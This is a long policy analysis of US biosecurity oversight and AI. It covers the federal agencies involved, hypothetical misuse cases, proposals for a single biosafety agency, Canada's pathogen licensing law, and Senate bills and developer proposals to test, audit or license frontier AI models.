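Customs and Border Protection can seize suspicious biological material, but its officers have no standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. An officer can't tell by looking whether a tube of clear liquid holds a harmless piece of DNA or part of a dangerous virus. The article describes the country's record of interception as "defined more by luck than by design".

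Better testing at airports would still leave a large gap, because genetic sequences emailed to collaborators and DNA that American suppliers ship within the country don't pass through customs.

If everyone misses the warning signs, doctors and health agencies may be the first to notice an outbreak. Patients need much the same care whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, so health officials, unlike investigators, can begin work without knowing its origin. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak, because the virus already circulates. The FBI might not learn for weeks that a crime had occurred, and a sample from a patient would not show which software, if any, was used.

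This is one reason to invest in microbial forensics, which traces a pathogen to its source. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense lists it as a need in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026). The commission is a privately funded group of former senior policymakers that has been assessing the country's biodefence since 2014.

### The main federal bodies

| Body | Mandate | Legal basis | Does it bind private actors? | Does it reach an AI model? |
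|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests frontier models | Commerce Department policy and agreements with developers | No | Only if the developer agrees or the weights are public |
| FBI | Investigates biological weapons crimes | 18 U.S.C. 175 and related sections | Yes | No, only people who misuse a model or knowingly help them |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Registers and inspects laboratories | Bioterrorism act of 2002 | Yes, if they hold listed agents | No |
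| NIH and other funders | Set conditions on research money | Grant terms, Executive Order 14292 and the July 2026 policy | Only those who accept the money | Rarely, since most computational work is exempt |
| NIST | Verifies DNA screening | National policy of November 2026 | Only suppliers that want customers with federal grants | No |
| BIS | Controls exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, for exports | It has done so once, on disputed grounds |
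| Customs and Border Protection | Inspects and seizes shipments | Customs law | Yes, at the border | No |
| Homeland Security's weapons coordinator | Coordinates the work of the former weapons office | Spending act for fiscal year 2026 | No | No |
| OSTP | Writes research policy | Executive orders | Only through other agencies | No |

Three hypothetical cases show how these powers work in practice.

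### A user who seems to want a weapon

A man in Denver spends a week asking a chatbot about a dangerous pathogen and mentions people he would like to hurt. The developer's monitoring flags the conversations, and an employee reads them.

The company doesn't have to tell any federal agency. It can close his account, call the FBI, do both or do neither. If it calls, FBI agents can interview him, find out what he has bought and ask a judge for a search warrant. If he has obtained a biological agent, or taken serious steps towards making one, prosecutors can charge him under section 175. His remarks about hurting people may be a crime even if he has done nothing else. Federal power is strongest in this case because the suspect is in the United States and there is evidence of his intent.

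The process can still fail at the start if the company closes the account and tells nobody. The man could then open an account with another developer, which would not know about the closure, or download an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Anthropic warned other companies in the chikungunya case, but it did so voluntarily.

A DNA supplier might also catch him. If he orders genetic material and the supplier screens him, it may notice that he has no laboratory or scientific job. The supplier won't know about his chatbot use, though, and the AI company won't know about the order. Only the FBI is likely to connect the two, and only if both companies report what they saw.

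Most real cases will also be less clear than this one. Without the remarks about hurting people, the FBI would know only that a man had an unusual interest in a disease, and it might not have grounds for a warrant. CAISI would have good reason to read the conversations, because they would show how someone tried to misuse a model outside a test, but it can't require the developer to share them.

### An unlisted agent in a private laboratory

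Suppose a start-up has venture capital but no government funding. Its scientists use a design tool to invent a virus that they hope will deliver a cancer drug, and they make it in a rented building. The virus isn't on any list, and it isn't a modified version of anything listed. Nobody knows yet whether it could spread between people.

A private company working with a virus that the Select Agent Program doesn't cover probably doesn't have to tell any federal agency. Federal research rules encourage private laboratories to set up equivalent reviews but don't require them, and the new DNA policy doesn't restrict where the company buys its material. A conscientious supplier might ask about the order, and the company could answer honestly. Some cities would require a biosafety committee, but most would not.

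The FBI also has little legal basis to act, because the scientists have a peaceful purpose and section 175 exempts genuine research. The lesser offence might apply if they had made far more of the virus than their work could justify, but carelessness alone is not a crime under the statute. The workplace safety regulator could act to protect the employees if one of them complained. HHS could add the virus to the select agent list, but only after learning of it.

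No federal body seems to keep a full register of private biology laboratories, so officials may not know there is anything to inspect. The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, was discovered by chance. Homeland Security Newswire reports more generally that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by accident. The start-up would be even harder to notice, since it might be a tidy, well-run business that followed every applicable rule.

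For most purposes, federal responsibility therefore begins when someone falls ill or asks for help. Of the three cases, this one worries biosafety specialists because everyone involved could mean well. AI makes this case more likely by letting a small team produce agents that no regulator has seen before, although designing a virus that is both functional and dangerous remains difficult.

### A university publishes a design tool

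A university group trains a powerful model on viral genomes, writes a paper about it and plans to post the weights online so that other scientists can use the model to design vaccines.

If the group has federal life-sciences funding, it will probably have to attest that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and a cautious university might ask its funder for advice before publishing. But the July 2026 policy assigns no one to clear the model for release. A privately funded group wouldn't even have to make the attestation.

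CAISI could offer to test the model beforehand, but the researchers could decline. A licence letter from BIS would have a doubtful legal basis, and the state laws on frontier models would rarely apply to a design tool. Section 175 requires that someone have a biological agent or try to get one, and the researchers have done neither.

Once the weights are public, CAISI can publish a warning and the funder can refuse the next grant, but neither can retrieve the copies. Publication also rules out the kind of monitoring that found the man in Denver, because a company cannot flag conversations with a model that someone runs on a private computer. The next chance to notice misuse is when somebody orders DNA.

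Publication can still be right, because open models let scientists without rich employers do useful work and let outsiders check the models for faults. But the decision to publish also affects people outside the university, and at present the university can make it alone.

### Is anyone in charge?

In its July summary of an earlier Congressional Research Service brief, Legis1 (2026) concluded that no federal agency has clear authority over the area where AI, biological research and synthetic biology meet. The two White House policies published since then added duties for funders, suppliers and NIST, but neither put a single agency in charge.

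The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense held a public meeting on AI and biological threats in June 2026 and then made AI the sixteenth priority in its technology programme. It wants the government to invest in forensics, disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, model evaluation and DNA order screening. These priorities are sensible, but at least three departments would have to coordinate to carry them out, and the list does not specify who should lead the work.

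The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urges Trump to provide that leadership by restoring the White House's own biodefence capacity and updating the national strategies before the next crisis. Staff close to the President can settle a dispute between two departments, which a coordinator inside one of them cannot. But they can't give either department a power that Congress has withheld, so a stronger White House team would help more with the man in Denver than with the start-up.

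GAO, Congress's auditor, has pressed Homeland Security for some time over fragmented and duplicated work. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, GAO's 2025 annual report on such work listed at least 20 recommendations that the department had not addressed and eight more that it had only partly addressed. The committee gave the department 180 days from the act's passage to explain the obstacles. The recommendations concern the department as a whole, so they are weak evidence about biodefence in particular, but they do suggest that scattering a specialist office across the department carries some risk.

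On 9 September 2026, two Republican chairmen on the House Science Committee, Brian Babin and Rich McCormick, wrote to the Energy Department, NIH and the National Science Foundation, asking each to identify gaps in biosecurity and any further authority or resources it needs (Mondaq, 2026). All three agencies mainly fund or carry out research, so their answers may contain little about private laboratories. A Senate bill, S. 4363, would have the next national biodefence threat assessment examine the risks of engineered biology and how to modernise the relevant powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it.

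There is a reasonable case for leaving responsibility spread across agencies. Inspecting a high-containment laboratory, investigating a suspect and testing an AI model require very different skills, and specialists probably learn more when they work with others in their field. Several agencies can also catch one another's mistakes. If the FBI dismisses a tip, a border officer may still stop the package. Callahan made a similar argument in 2024 about having several legal routes to the same culprit. Her defence of the weapons office is consistent with that argument, since she wanted specialists to have their own office rather than one agency to run everything.

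But redundancy requires at least two agencies that can act on the same problem. Several agencies might get involved in the case of the man in Denver, but the start-up and the university group might not deal with any until after the virus had escaped or the weights were public. Closer coordination among existing agencies would not change that.

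## Should one agency oversee biosafety and biosecurity?

Several expert groups want Congress to put one body in charge of biosafety and biosecurity. Their proposals would move existing powers into a single agency and also create powers that no agency has now. Congress could make either change without the other. Moving existing powers might save time and paperwork, but those powers would still not cover the start-up with the unlisted virus.

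### The commission's recommendation

Much of the current debate goes back to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress charged in 2022 with finding ways to keep the United States ahead in biotechnology. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) is mostly about competition with China, and the commission's main request is for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years. But in recommendation 4.4a, it also asks Congress to direct the executive branch to make biotechnology safer and more secure.

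NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* explains the reasoning. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different timetables. Many of them treat biosafety and biosecurity as peripheral to their main work. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on DNA screening and 10 to modernise its policies on research with dangerous pathogens. It also doesn't routinely check whether its rules work, so nobody knows how much safety they provide or how much useful research they prevent.

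NSCEB suggests a new entity with five jobs. It would look for emerging risks, partly through a system that lets laboratories report problems without blame. It would fund research on safety tools, promote good practice and work with other countries. It would also take over and enforce the rules, beginning with the Select Agent Program and DNA screening. Eventually it would license every laboratory working at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels of containment. Licensing would be a new power, and it would apply to private laboratories as well as those with grants.

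The commission considers the Commerce Department the "logical place" for this entity because the department promotes innovation and, through NIST, already sets technical standards. But it calls the entity "one solution", a weaker endorsement than some later summaries suggest. It separately recommends a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, which would coordinate agencies' work on competition and regulation but would not inspect laboratories.

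AI has a small part in the plan. The entity could fund machine-learning tools for assessing how worrying a new genetic sequence is, and help other agencies adapt policies where biotechnology overlaps with other technologies. NSCEB does not propose giving the entity power over companies that make AI models.

### The streetlight effect

In a 2026 paper, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, makes the most developed argument for a new institution. It says federal agencies suffer from a "streetlight effect", in which each agency notices the problems its own tools can address and tends to miss the rest.

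The paper gives four examples. NIH's biosafety rules don't cover institutions without federal funding. Scientists who use nothing on the select agent list may conclude that their work raises no security concerns. BIS focuses on items whose export it can control. Officials who carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, focus on states that might want them, not on civilian research that someone could misuse.

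These examples involve two different problems. Some scientists stop thinking about security once they have checked the list. NIH knows that private laboratories exist but has no authority over them. A new agency might fix the first problem through better management, but only Congress can fix the second, and it could do so without creating an agency.

The Federation of American Scientists then lists seven requirements for any solution. Most are abstract, so each appears here with an example.

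1. Officials should identify a concern before choosing a tool, and keep the two decisions separate. Faced with a virus designed by AI, they would first ask what it could do, not whether it is on a list.
2. People from several sectors should help to identify concerns, and no single sector should dominate. A panel on bird flu research might include virologists, poultry farmers, vaccine makers and security officials.
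3. Oversight should cover all stages of research and all sources of money. It would therefore include the start-up, and also a customer who sends designs to an automated "cloud laboratory" and never touches a test tube.
4. The institution should be able to create new kinds of rules and tools. The paper's own example is a no-fault system for reporting suspicious DNA orders.
5. Officials should test a rule before imposing it on everyone. Ten DNA suppliers might try out a shared system for spotting orders that a customer has split among them, with legal protection during the trial.
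6. The institution should see its solutions through to implementation. If it recommends a new screening standard, it should also make sure that suppliers adopt it and that it works.
7. Officials should update oversight regularly, as companies update software. If a new design tool produces sequences that screening misses, the agency would issue a revised standard, with a version number and a date.

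The Federation of American Scientists would accept any arrangement that meets all seven requirements, and doesn't say where in government it should be. The requirements are a useful checklist, but some conflict. Frequent updates help the government keep up with AI, while a company building a laboratory wants to know that the rules won't change before it opens. Consulting every sector also takes time, and slowness is one of the main criticisms of the present system in the paper.

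The paper claims that an agency built to this design would have had DNA screening running in 18 months instead of two decades. This can't be checked. Part of the delay came from having no agency to give the job to, but part came from having no law that bound private suppliers, and without such a law a new agency could not have compelled them either. A single agency could also develop its own streetlight effect and, if its main tool were a licence, start to see every problem as a licensing problem.

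The groups that favour consolidation aren't entirely independent sources of support for it. Sam Weiss Evans, the contact for the paper, spoke for the commission at a Capitol Hill event in September 2025, according to NTI's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*. NTI itself endorses the commission's proposal. Their agreement is closer to one shared argument than to several separate findings, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

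### What section 6 of S. 3741 would do

Supporters describe section 6 of Cotton and Klobuchar's Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), as the first legislative step towards the commission's idea. The section would give the director of OSTP 90 days from enactment to assess federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and write a plan to improve it, but it would not create an agency.

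The assessment would have to cover every federal power and programme in the field, which agency holds each one, and whether the agency uses it effectively. It would also have to identify overlaps and gaps, include consultation with industry and universities, and evaluate how consolidation "should be implemented". Within 90 days of finishing, the director would send Congress the findings and the plan. The accompanying report would recommend what new powers, if any, the government needs, which existing powers should come under a common entity, and whether that requires creating a new entity.

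The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because the instructions for the assessment are written as if some consolidation will happen, while those for the report leave the question open. An OSTP director who did not want a new agency could probably comply by recommending closer cooperation among existing ones.

The director would also have to start carrying out the plan within 90 days of completing it, so Congress might receive it on the same day that officials began to implement it. Those officials could do only what existing law allows. OSTP couldn't transfer the Select Agent Program to Commerce, because Congress gave the program to HHS and the Agriculture Department by statute, but OSTP could arrange joint inspections or merge overlapping guidance.

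In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome the bill but call the 90-day timeline "ambitious". OSTP's long delays with its research and screening policies suggest they are right.

Another section would have NIST set up a "governance sandbox", where officials and outside experts could test safety tools and new forms of oversight. This resembles the fifth requirement on the Federation's list. But NIST would have a year to set it up, and by then OSTP should have been carrying out its plan for months. The bill would require OSTP to consider adding any promising results later. The bill never mentions artificial intelligence, so whether the assessment covered AI models would depend mostly on how OSTP understood "biosecurity". The bill will lapse in January unless Congress enacts it first.

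### Four designs

An independent agency would be the most ambitious option. In September 2025, NTI listed this first among its recommendations to Congress, calling for an "agile and independent" agency that would cover human, animal and plant health, close the gaps in oversight of research that someone could misuse, and coordinate with CAISI on AI. Such an agency could take over the Select Agent Program and the permits for importing pathogens, keep a register of high-containment laboratories, and investigate accidents much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Congress would have to pass a new law before the agency could regulate private research.

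*Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, a February 2026 report from a CSIS working group by Friedrichs and three co-authors, also backs the commission's Commerce design. It calls for a "unitary entity" in Commerce that could monitor compliance, collect accident reports and "interrupt irresponsible research". The entity would oversee any laboratory that works with pathogens of pandemic potential, including pathogens that threaten cattle or wheat. For AI, the report turns to a different agency and would require OSTP to work with frontier developers on safety and security practices.

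NTI also proposes a lead agency, but with a much smaller job. Congress would require every agency that funds research that could be misused to consider the biological risks before awarding money. The lead agency, which could be new or existing, would set and administer good practice for those reviews. NTI intends it to exist alongside the independent agency. On its own, a lead agency would be cheap and quick to set up, but it would affect only federally funded work.

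The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (S. 854, 2025), from Rand Paul and the Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, would move decisions about risky grants from the agencies that fund them to a new independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The President would appoint its nine members, including five scientists and two national security experts, all seven from outside government. According to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*, the board could permit or pause federally funded high-risk research, or require changes to it. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, says the bill authorises $30 million a year for ten years and that violators could lose their funding.

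| Design | Where it would be | Main powers | Private research | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | Outside existing departments | Policy and oversight; inspection and enforcement if Congress grants them | Only under a new law | Coordinates with CAISI |
| Commerce entity | Commerce Department | Licensing, enforcement, safety research | Yes, under a new law | Limited; CSIS gives AI developers to OSTP |
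| Lead agency | New or existing agency | Good practice for reviews before funding | No | No specific role |
| Review board | New independent board | Binding decisions on risky federal grants | No | Perhaps some federally funded computational work |

The bill may give the board authority over more AI research than its sponsors intended. It defines life-sciences research to include bioinformatics, and risky research to include work that could produce harmful "knowledge" about certain pathogens. A federal grant to train a model that predicts how Ebola virus might escape a vaccine could arguably qualify, even if nobody planned to make the virus. The July 2026 research policy does not restrict most such work.

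That policy's review body reduces the need for the board, but it can only advise the funding agencies, while the board's decisions would bind them. A Senate committee approved the bill on 30 July 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and it has been on the Senate calendar since September 2025. It too will lapse in January, when Peters retires from the Senate and Paul's party goes into the minority.

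Even the Commerce entity might miss the start-up. The commission would license laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, but scientists who wrongly believe that their new virus is a harmless way to deliver a drug would probably work at level 2, outside the licensing system. To catch them, the law would have to cover ordinary pathogen work, which would make it much more expensive.

### How Canada does it

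Canada has a law of that kind. Before 2009, its federal rules mainly covered laboratories that imported human pathogens, so a laboratory that obtained the same organism within the country could largely avoid them. The Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 requires a licence for work with most organisms that make people ill. It applies to universities, companies, hospitals and government laboratories, whoever pays for the research.

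The Public Health Agency of Canada administers the act. It sorts pathogens into four risk groups and requires a licence for activities such as storing, growing, importing and transferring certain toxins and any pathogen in the three highest groups. Laboratories must appoint a biological safety officer and report accidental exposures, and people who work with the most sensitive agents need a security clearance. Licensed research institutions must also explain how they manage biosafety and biosecurity risks, including the risk that someone could misuse the work.

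The act also requires a licence for any unlisted organism that fits the legal description of one of the upper three risk groups. If the start-up were in Toronto and its new virus could cause disease in people, the start-up would need a licence. Its scientists might still misjudge the virus's risk, but they would probably already hold a licence for other viruses in their freezer, so the regulator would at least know about the laboratory and could inspect it.

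The Canadian act excludes pathogens in their natural environment, organisms in the lowest risk group, and some diagnostic work that doesn't involve growing the organism. Other laws cover diseases that affect only animals or plants, so Canada doesn't have a single biosafety law. A genetic sequence on a computer is not a pathogen under the act, so a Canadian university could publish a model that designs viruses without asking the public health agency.

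There is little evidence on the act's results. The agency collects reports of laboratory exposures and publishes them every year. There are usually several dozen incidents, serious illness is rare, and failure to follow standard procedures is a common cause. Having these figures is a real benefit, since the United States has no comparable ones for all its laboratories. But they can't show whether the act made accidents less common, because reporting became compulsory only when the act came fully into force in December 2015, and there is no good earlier figure for comparison.

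Canada also took more than six years to apply the act in full after passing it. That pace is reasonable for a law affecting every hospital and university in the country, but it suggests that 18 months is optimistic for a new American agency.

The act did not prevent trouble at the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, Canada's highest-containment laboratory. In 2019 the laboratory shipped Ebola and Nipah-type viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Two of its scientists lost their jobs in 2021 after security investigators concluded that they had hidden some ties to Chinese institutions. The Public Health Agency of Canada, which enforces the act, also runs the Winnipeg laboratory.

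### When the funder is also the overseer

The United States has similar conflicts of interest. NIH funds much of the country's pathogen research and also helps decide which projects need special scrutiny. An official who has supported a virologist for ten years might have to decide whether her next project is too dangerous. Rejecting it would waste some of the earlier investment and might embarrass NIH, so even an honest official could give her the benefit of the doubt.

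NIH has made very few referrals for special review, which fits this worry but doesn't prove it. The CDC and the Agriculture Department have a related problem because they regulate laboratories that hold select agents and also run some themselves. They have dealt with this partly by inspecting each other's laboratories. Still, in 2014 dozens of workers at the CDC's laboratories in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax after colleagues failed to kill the bacteria properly.

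Congress has solved a conflict like this before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

This history poses a problem for the proposal to put oversight in Commerce. Supporters favor the department because it promotes innovation, but its interest in helping American biotechnology companies grow also gives it a reason to regulate them leniently. Moving oversight from NIH to Commerce would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another. The new entity would be an improvement in that it would not fund dangerous research, but it would pay for safety tools and then decide whether laboratories should have to use them.

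Making oversight more independent can also reduce its expertise. In 2017 GAO named five elements of good oversight: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, openness and the authority to enforce rules. NIH is weak on independence but strong on expertise, because its staff read thousands of grant applications and know what is new. A small independent agency could have to rely on the scientists it regulates to explain their own work. The review board in S. 854 would include working scientists, which helps with expertise but may bring back some of the conflict of interest.

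### Would a merger do more harm than good?

Opponents of consolidation can point to the Department of Homeland Security. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies, with about 180,000 employees, in a department that opened in 2003. GAO put the reorganisation on its list of high-risk government programmes that year, and more than two decades later some of the department's management functions were still on it. Many people blamed the merger for weakening the Federal Emergency Management Agency before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Congress restored some of the agency's autonomy in 2006. Congress didn't consolidate its own oversight of the department, which the 9/11 Commission found in 2004 answered to at least 88 committees and subcommittees.

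A biosafety agency would be far smaller, with perhaps hundreds or a few thousand employees, so its supporters can fairly say that the comparison exaggerates the danger. NSCEB would also move the Select Agent Program and DNA screening first and update other policies over time. But small mergers can fail too. Homeland Security's weapons office closed this year, less than a decade after it was formed by combining a nuclear detection office with much of the department's health office.

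Losing specialists may be a greater danger than the cost of moving. An inspector who can spot a badly designed airlock in a level 4 laboratory is hard to replace. When the Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City in 2019, most of the affected employees left rather than relocate. Congress could avoid much of this loss by changing who employs the inspectors without changing where they work. They might still leave if they thought the new agency would be badly run or wouldn't last.

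Mergers also give governments a chance to make cuts. The Trump administration moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, which already handled other biodefence work. The Atlantic Council sees some sense in the move, because having a separate office had divided the work, but notes that staff cuts left fewer officials to do it. The CSIS group observes that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats and none has fully carried it out. A shortage of money and attention would explain that record just as well as scattered authority does, and a new agency would not necessarily get more of either.

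With a single agency, one bad director, hostile appropriations bill or successful lobbying campaign could also weaken the whole system at once. Legal independence would give the agency only partial protection, since in February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review.

Supporters can reply that several agencies provide no backup when none of them has the power to act, as in the start-up's case. Consolidation also needn't include everything. NSCEB would leave criminal investigation with the FBI, and nobody proposes merging CAISI into the new body. A separate watchdog could provide another check. Under S. 854, for example, GAO would audit the board.

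### Who would bear the burden?

A single agency might speed up some scientists' work, though scientists worry that a powerful new regulator would slow it. A university that holds select agents, modifies viruses with NIH money and imports samples deals with several sets of rules and inspectors. One agency could replace these with a single application and a joint inspection. The commission's complaint about repeated inspections concerns this kind of unnecessary burden.

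The start-up would bear more of a burden, because it now has almost none. A licence might delay its work by weeks and require it to pay part of a safety officer's salary. That is reasonable for a company making new human viruses, but not for one that uses a mild gut bacterium to test a food additive. Canada requires a licence for both kinds of work if the organism is in Risk Group 2 or higher, and some microbiologists there objected to that when Parliament was considering the act.

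Canada has roughly a thousand licences, many of which cover a whole university or hospital. Adjusted for population, a similar American system would have between 8,000 and 9,000. Inspecting every licence holder once a year would require many times more inspections than the Select Agent Program carries out now, so the new agency would need far more inspectors or would have to require only a simple registration from most laboratories. Registration would be enough for officials to know that the start-up existed, and it would cost the company very little.

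Congress could introduce registration without merging agencies by giving the CDC authority over unlisted human pathogens and private laboratories. This would close the gap in the start-up's case sooner than a new agency could, and inspectors could stay in their jobs. But it would not remove the CDC's conflict of interest or make anyone responsible for the next unfamiliar technology, and those problems are the better reasons for a new agency. Neither expanding the CDC's authority nor creating a new agency would give anyone control over the university's design tool.

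Congress may do neither. In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, a critique of the CSIS report, Al Mauroni sees "little to no desire by Congress to actually change anything in this area". NTI is more hopeful and says Congress has acted on more than half of the commission's 49 recommendations. But acting on a recommendation can mean much less than passing a law, and funding research is easier than taking powers away from existing departments and the committees that oversee them.

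A serious accident or attack could change that quickly. Congress passed the Select Agent Program's current statute within a year of the anthrax letters and created the Department of Homeland Security a few months later. Evans and colleagues want a detailed, bipartisan plan ready before S. 3741 or a similar bill becomes law. That would help even opponents of a merger, because they would have more time to argue for a narrower law than in the weeks after an outbreak.

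## Should a federal authority license or audit AI models?

A merged biosafety agency would have no say over the university's design tool, because its authority would start with laboratory work. Other proposals would give the federal government authority over the model itself. They differ mainly in what happens when a test goes badly. A developer that needs a licence can't release a model until an official agrees. In an audit, an outsider checks and reports on the developer's tests and safeguards, but the developer may still be free to release the model.

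### The Romney framework and its bill

In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed licences for the most powerful future models. In their letter, posted on the website of Reed's office, they called the proposal an attempt to start a dialogue. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024) would cover a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

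A developer would notify the oversight body before training a model, build in safeguards against those four kinds of misuse, protect the model from theft, and get a licence before releasing it. Licences would be tiered by risk, so a low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. Tiers would suit biology well, since a virologist could keep using a model that the public couldn't.

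The senators compared four places to put the oversight body. A committee of several agencies, modelled on the one that reviews foreign investment in American companies, could draw on specialists from each agency, but any one agency might slow it down. The Commerce Department already has NIST for standards and BIS for enforcement, though it also promotes the industry. The Energy Department has powerful computers, national laboratories and long experience handling secrets. A new agency could be built around risks that fit no existing department, but it would start with no staff.

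In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, chose the Commerce Department. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an AI Safety Review Office there and authorised $50 million for it, five times what CAISI now receives. The office would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers above the framework's threshold would run the test and submit the results, which the office could take up to 90 days to review. If it found that a developer hadn't done enough to reduce the risks, it could prohibit deployment, including posting the weights. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Fines would go up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

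This is weaker than a licence because the office could choose whether to review a model, and a developer that heard nothing could go ahead. The bill also didn't expressly require developers to wait during a review, although Commerce could have addressed that in its regulations.

The test would have compared what a person could do with a model to what they could do without any model above the threshold. That is close to the definition of uplift, and it makes more sense than asking whether a model can provide dangerous information. But the baseline would include everything below the threshold, such as open-weight design tools. As those tools improve, each new chatbot adds less to what people can already do, so the office would have less reason to block it.

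The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI systems escaping human control, objected in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that the framework dealt with misuse but not with this risk. The bill still kept the narrow scope. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Romney left the Senate at the same time. Hassan is still in the Senate and could revive it.

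### Mandatory tests at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also proposed licences in a 2023 framework, available on Blumenthal's Senate website. It called for an oversight body that could audit companies seeking a licence. Their September 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would require tests instead.

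The proposal covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. The developer would have to take part in a classified testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. Expert teams would try to break the model's safeguards, and the department would give the developer a formal report. A developer that refused to take part would owe at least $1 million a day and couldn't deploy its model, openly or otherwise. But a developer that took part could deploy its model immediately after the report, even if the report found serious problems.

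The bill never mentions biology. The dangers it lists include loss of control, damage to labour markets, and weaponisation by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government". The man in Denver, who wants to hurt people he knows, fits that wording poorly. The department could still test for biological risks, and would probably want to, but the bill doesn't require it.

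Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding and argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation and would lead to a formal regulatory system. That is probably right, since the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. The sponsors argue that Congress should collect evidence before it decides what to regulate, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But collecting that evidence without new funding would be hard, because CAISI already struggles to recruit testers on $10 million.

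As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page for S. 2938 listed no action since the bill's referral to committee. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it.

### Standards without enforcement

The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) relies on voluntary standards and support for research. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. Like H.R. 9363 in the House, it would write CAISI into law. It would also set up shared AI testing sites with the national laboratories. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Young, 2026) presents these sites as a way to speed up innovation.

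The bill has no computing threshold and no penalties. CAISI would assess AI systems using information that is public or that companies choose to provide. CAISI's 17 functions would include examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and developing best practices on data quality for models trained on biological and other scientific data. The bill expressly gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

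Its confidentiality clause would let only CAISI and the company see material the company marked confidential. Other agencies could receive only combined information with identifying details removed. Companies would share more on those terms. But if a company's confidential test results showed that its chatbot could guide a beginner through making a virus, CAISI apparently couldn't show them to the FBI or HHS. A short exception for serious threats would fix this.

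Modern Action, another bill tracker, still listed S. 3952 as in committee at the end of August, and the Congressional Research Service described it as a proposal in mid-November. It too lapses in January.

### What the developers want

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to:

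- test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research
- publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model and an overall risk report every six months
- tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days
- hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk reports and publish a review of them.

Under Anthropic's proposal, an unspecified agency would enforce these duties with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also wants the government to have a way to stop a dangerous model, such as barring a developer from further releases until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restricting a model already in use.

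To prevent abuse of that power, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court, and that it should treat equally capable models alike. Critics of Lutnick's letter, sent the same month, complained that it met neither condition. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own judgement of the risk. If the evaluator had cleared a model but officials had classified evidence that it could help terrorists, the officials would first have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. That seems too strict for biological weapons, where the government may well know more than any evaluator.

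OpenAI released *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The plan would make CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI safety. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI wants the government to evaluate the most capable models before release but not to decide whether companies may release them.

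By September OpenAI sounded more urgent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs its global affairs, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" of the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't say which official could order a company to stop or what would happen if it refused.

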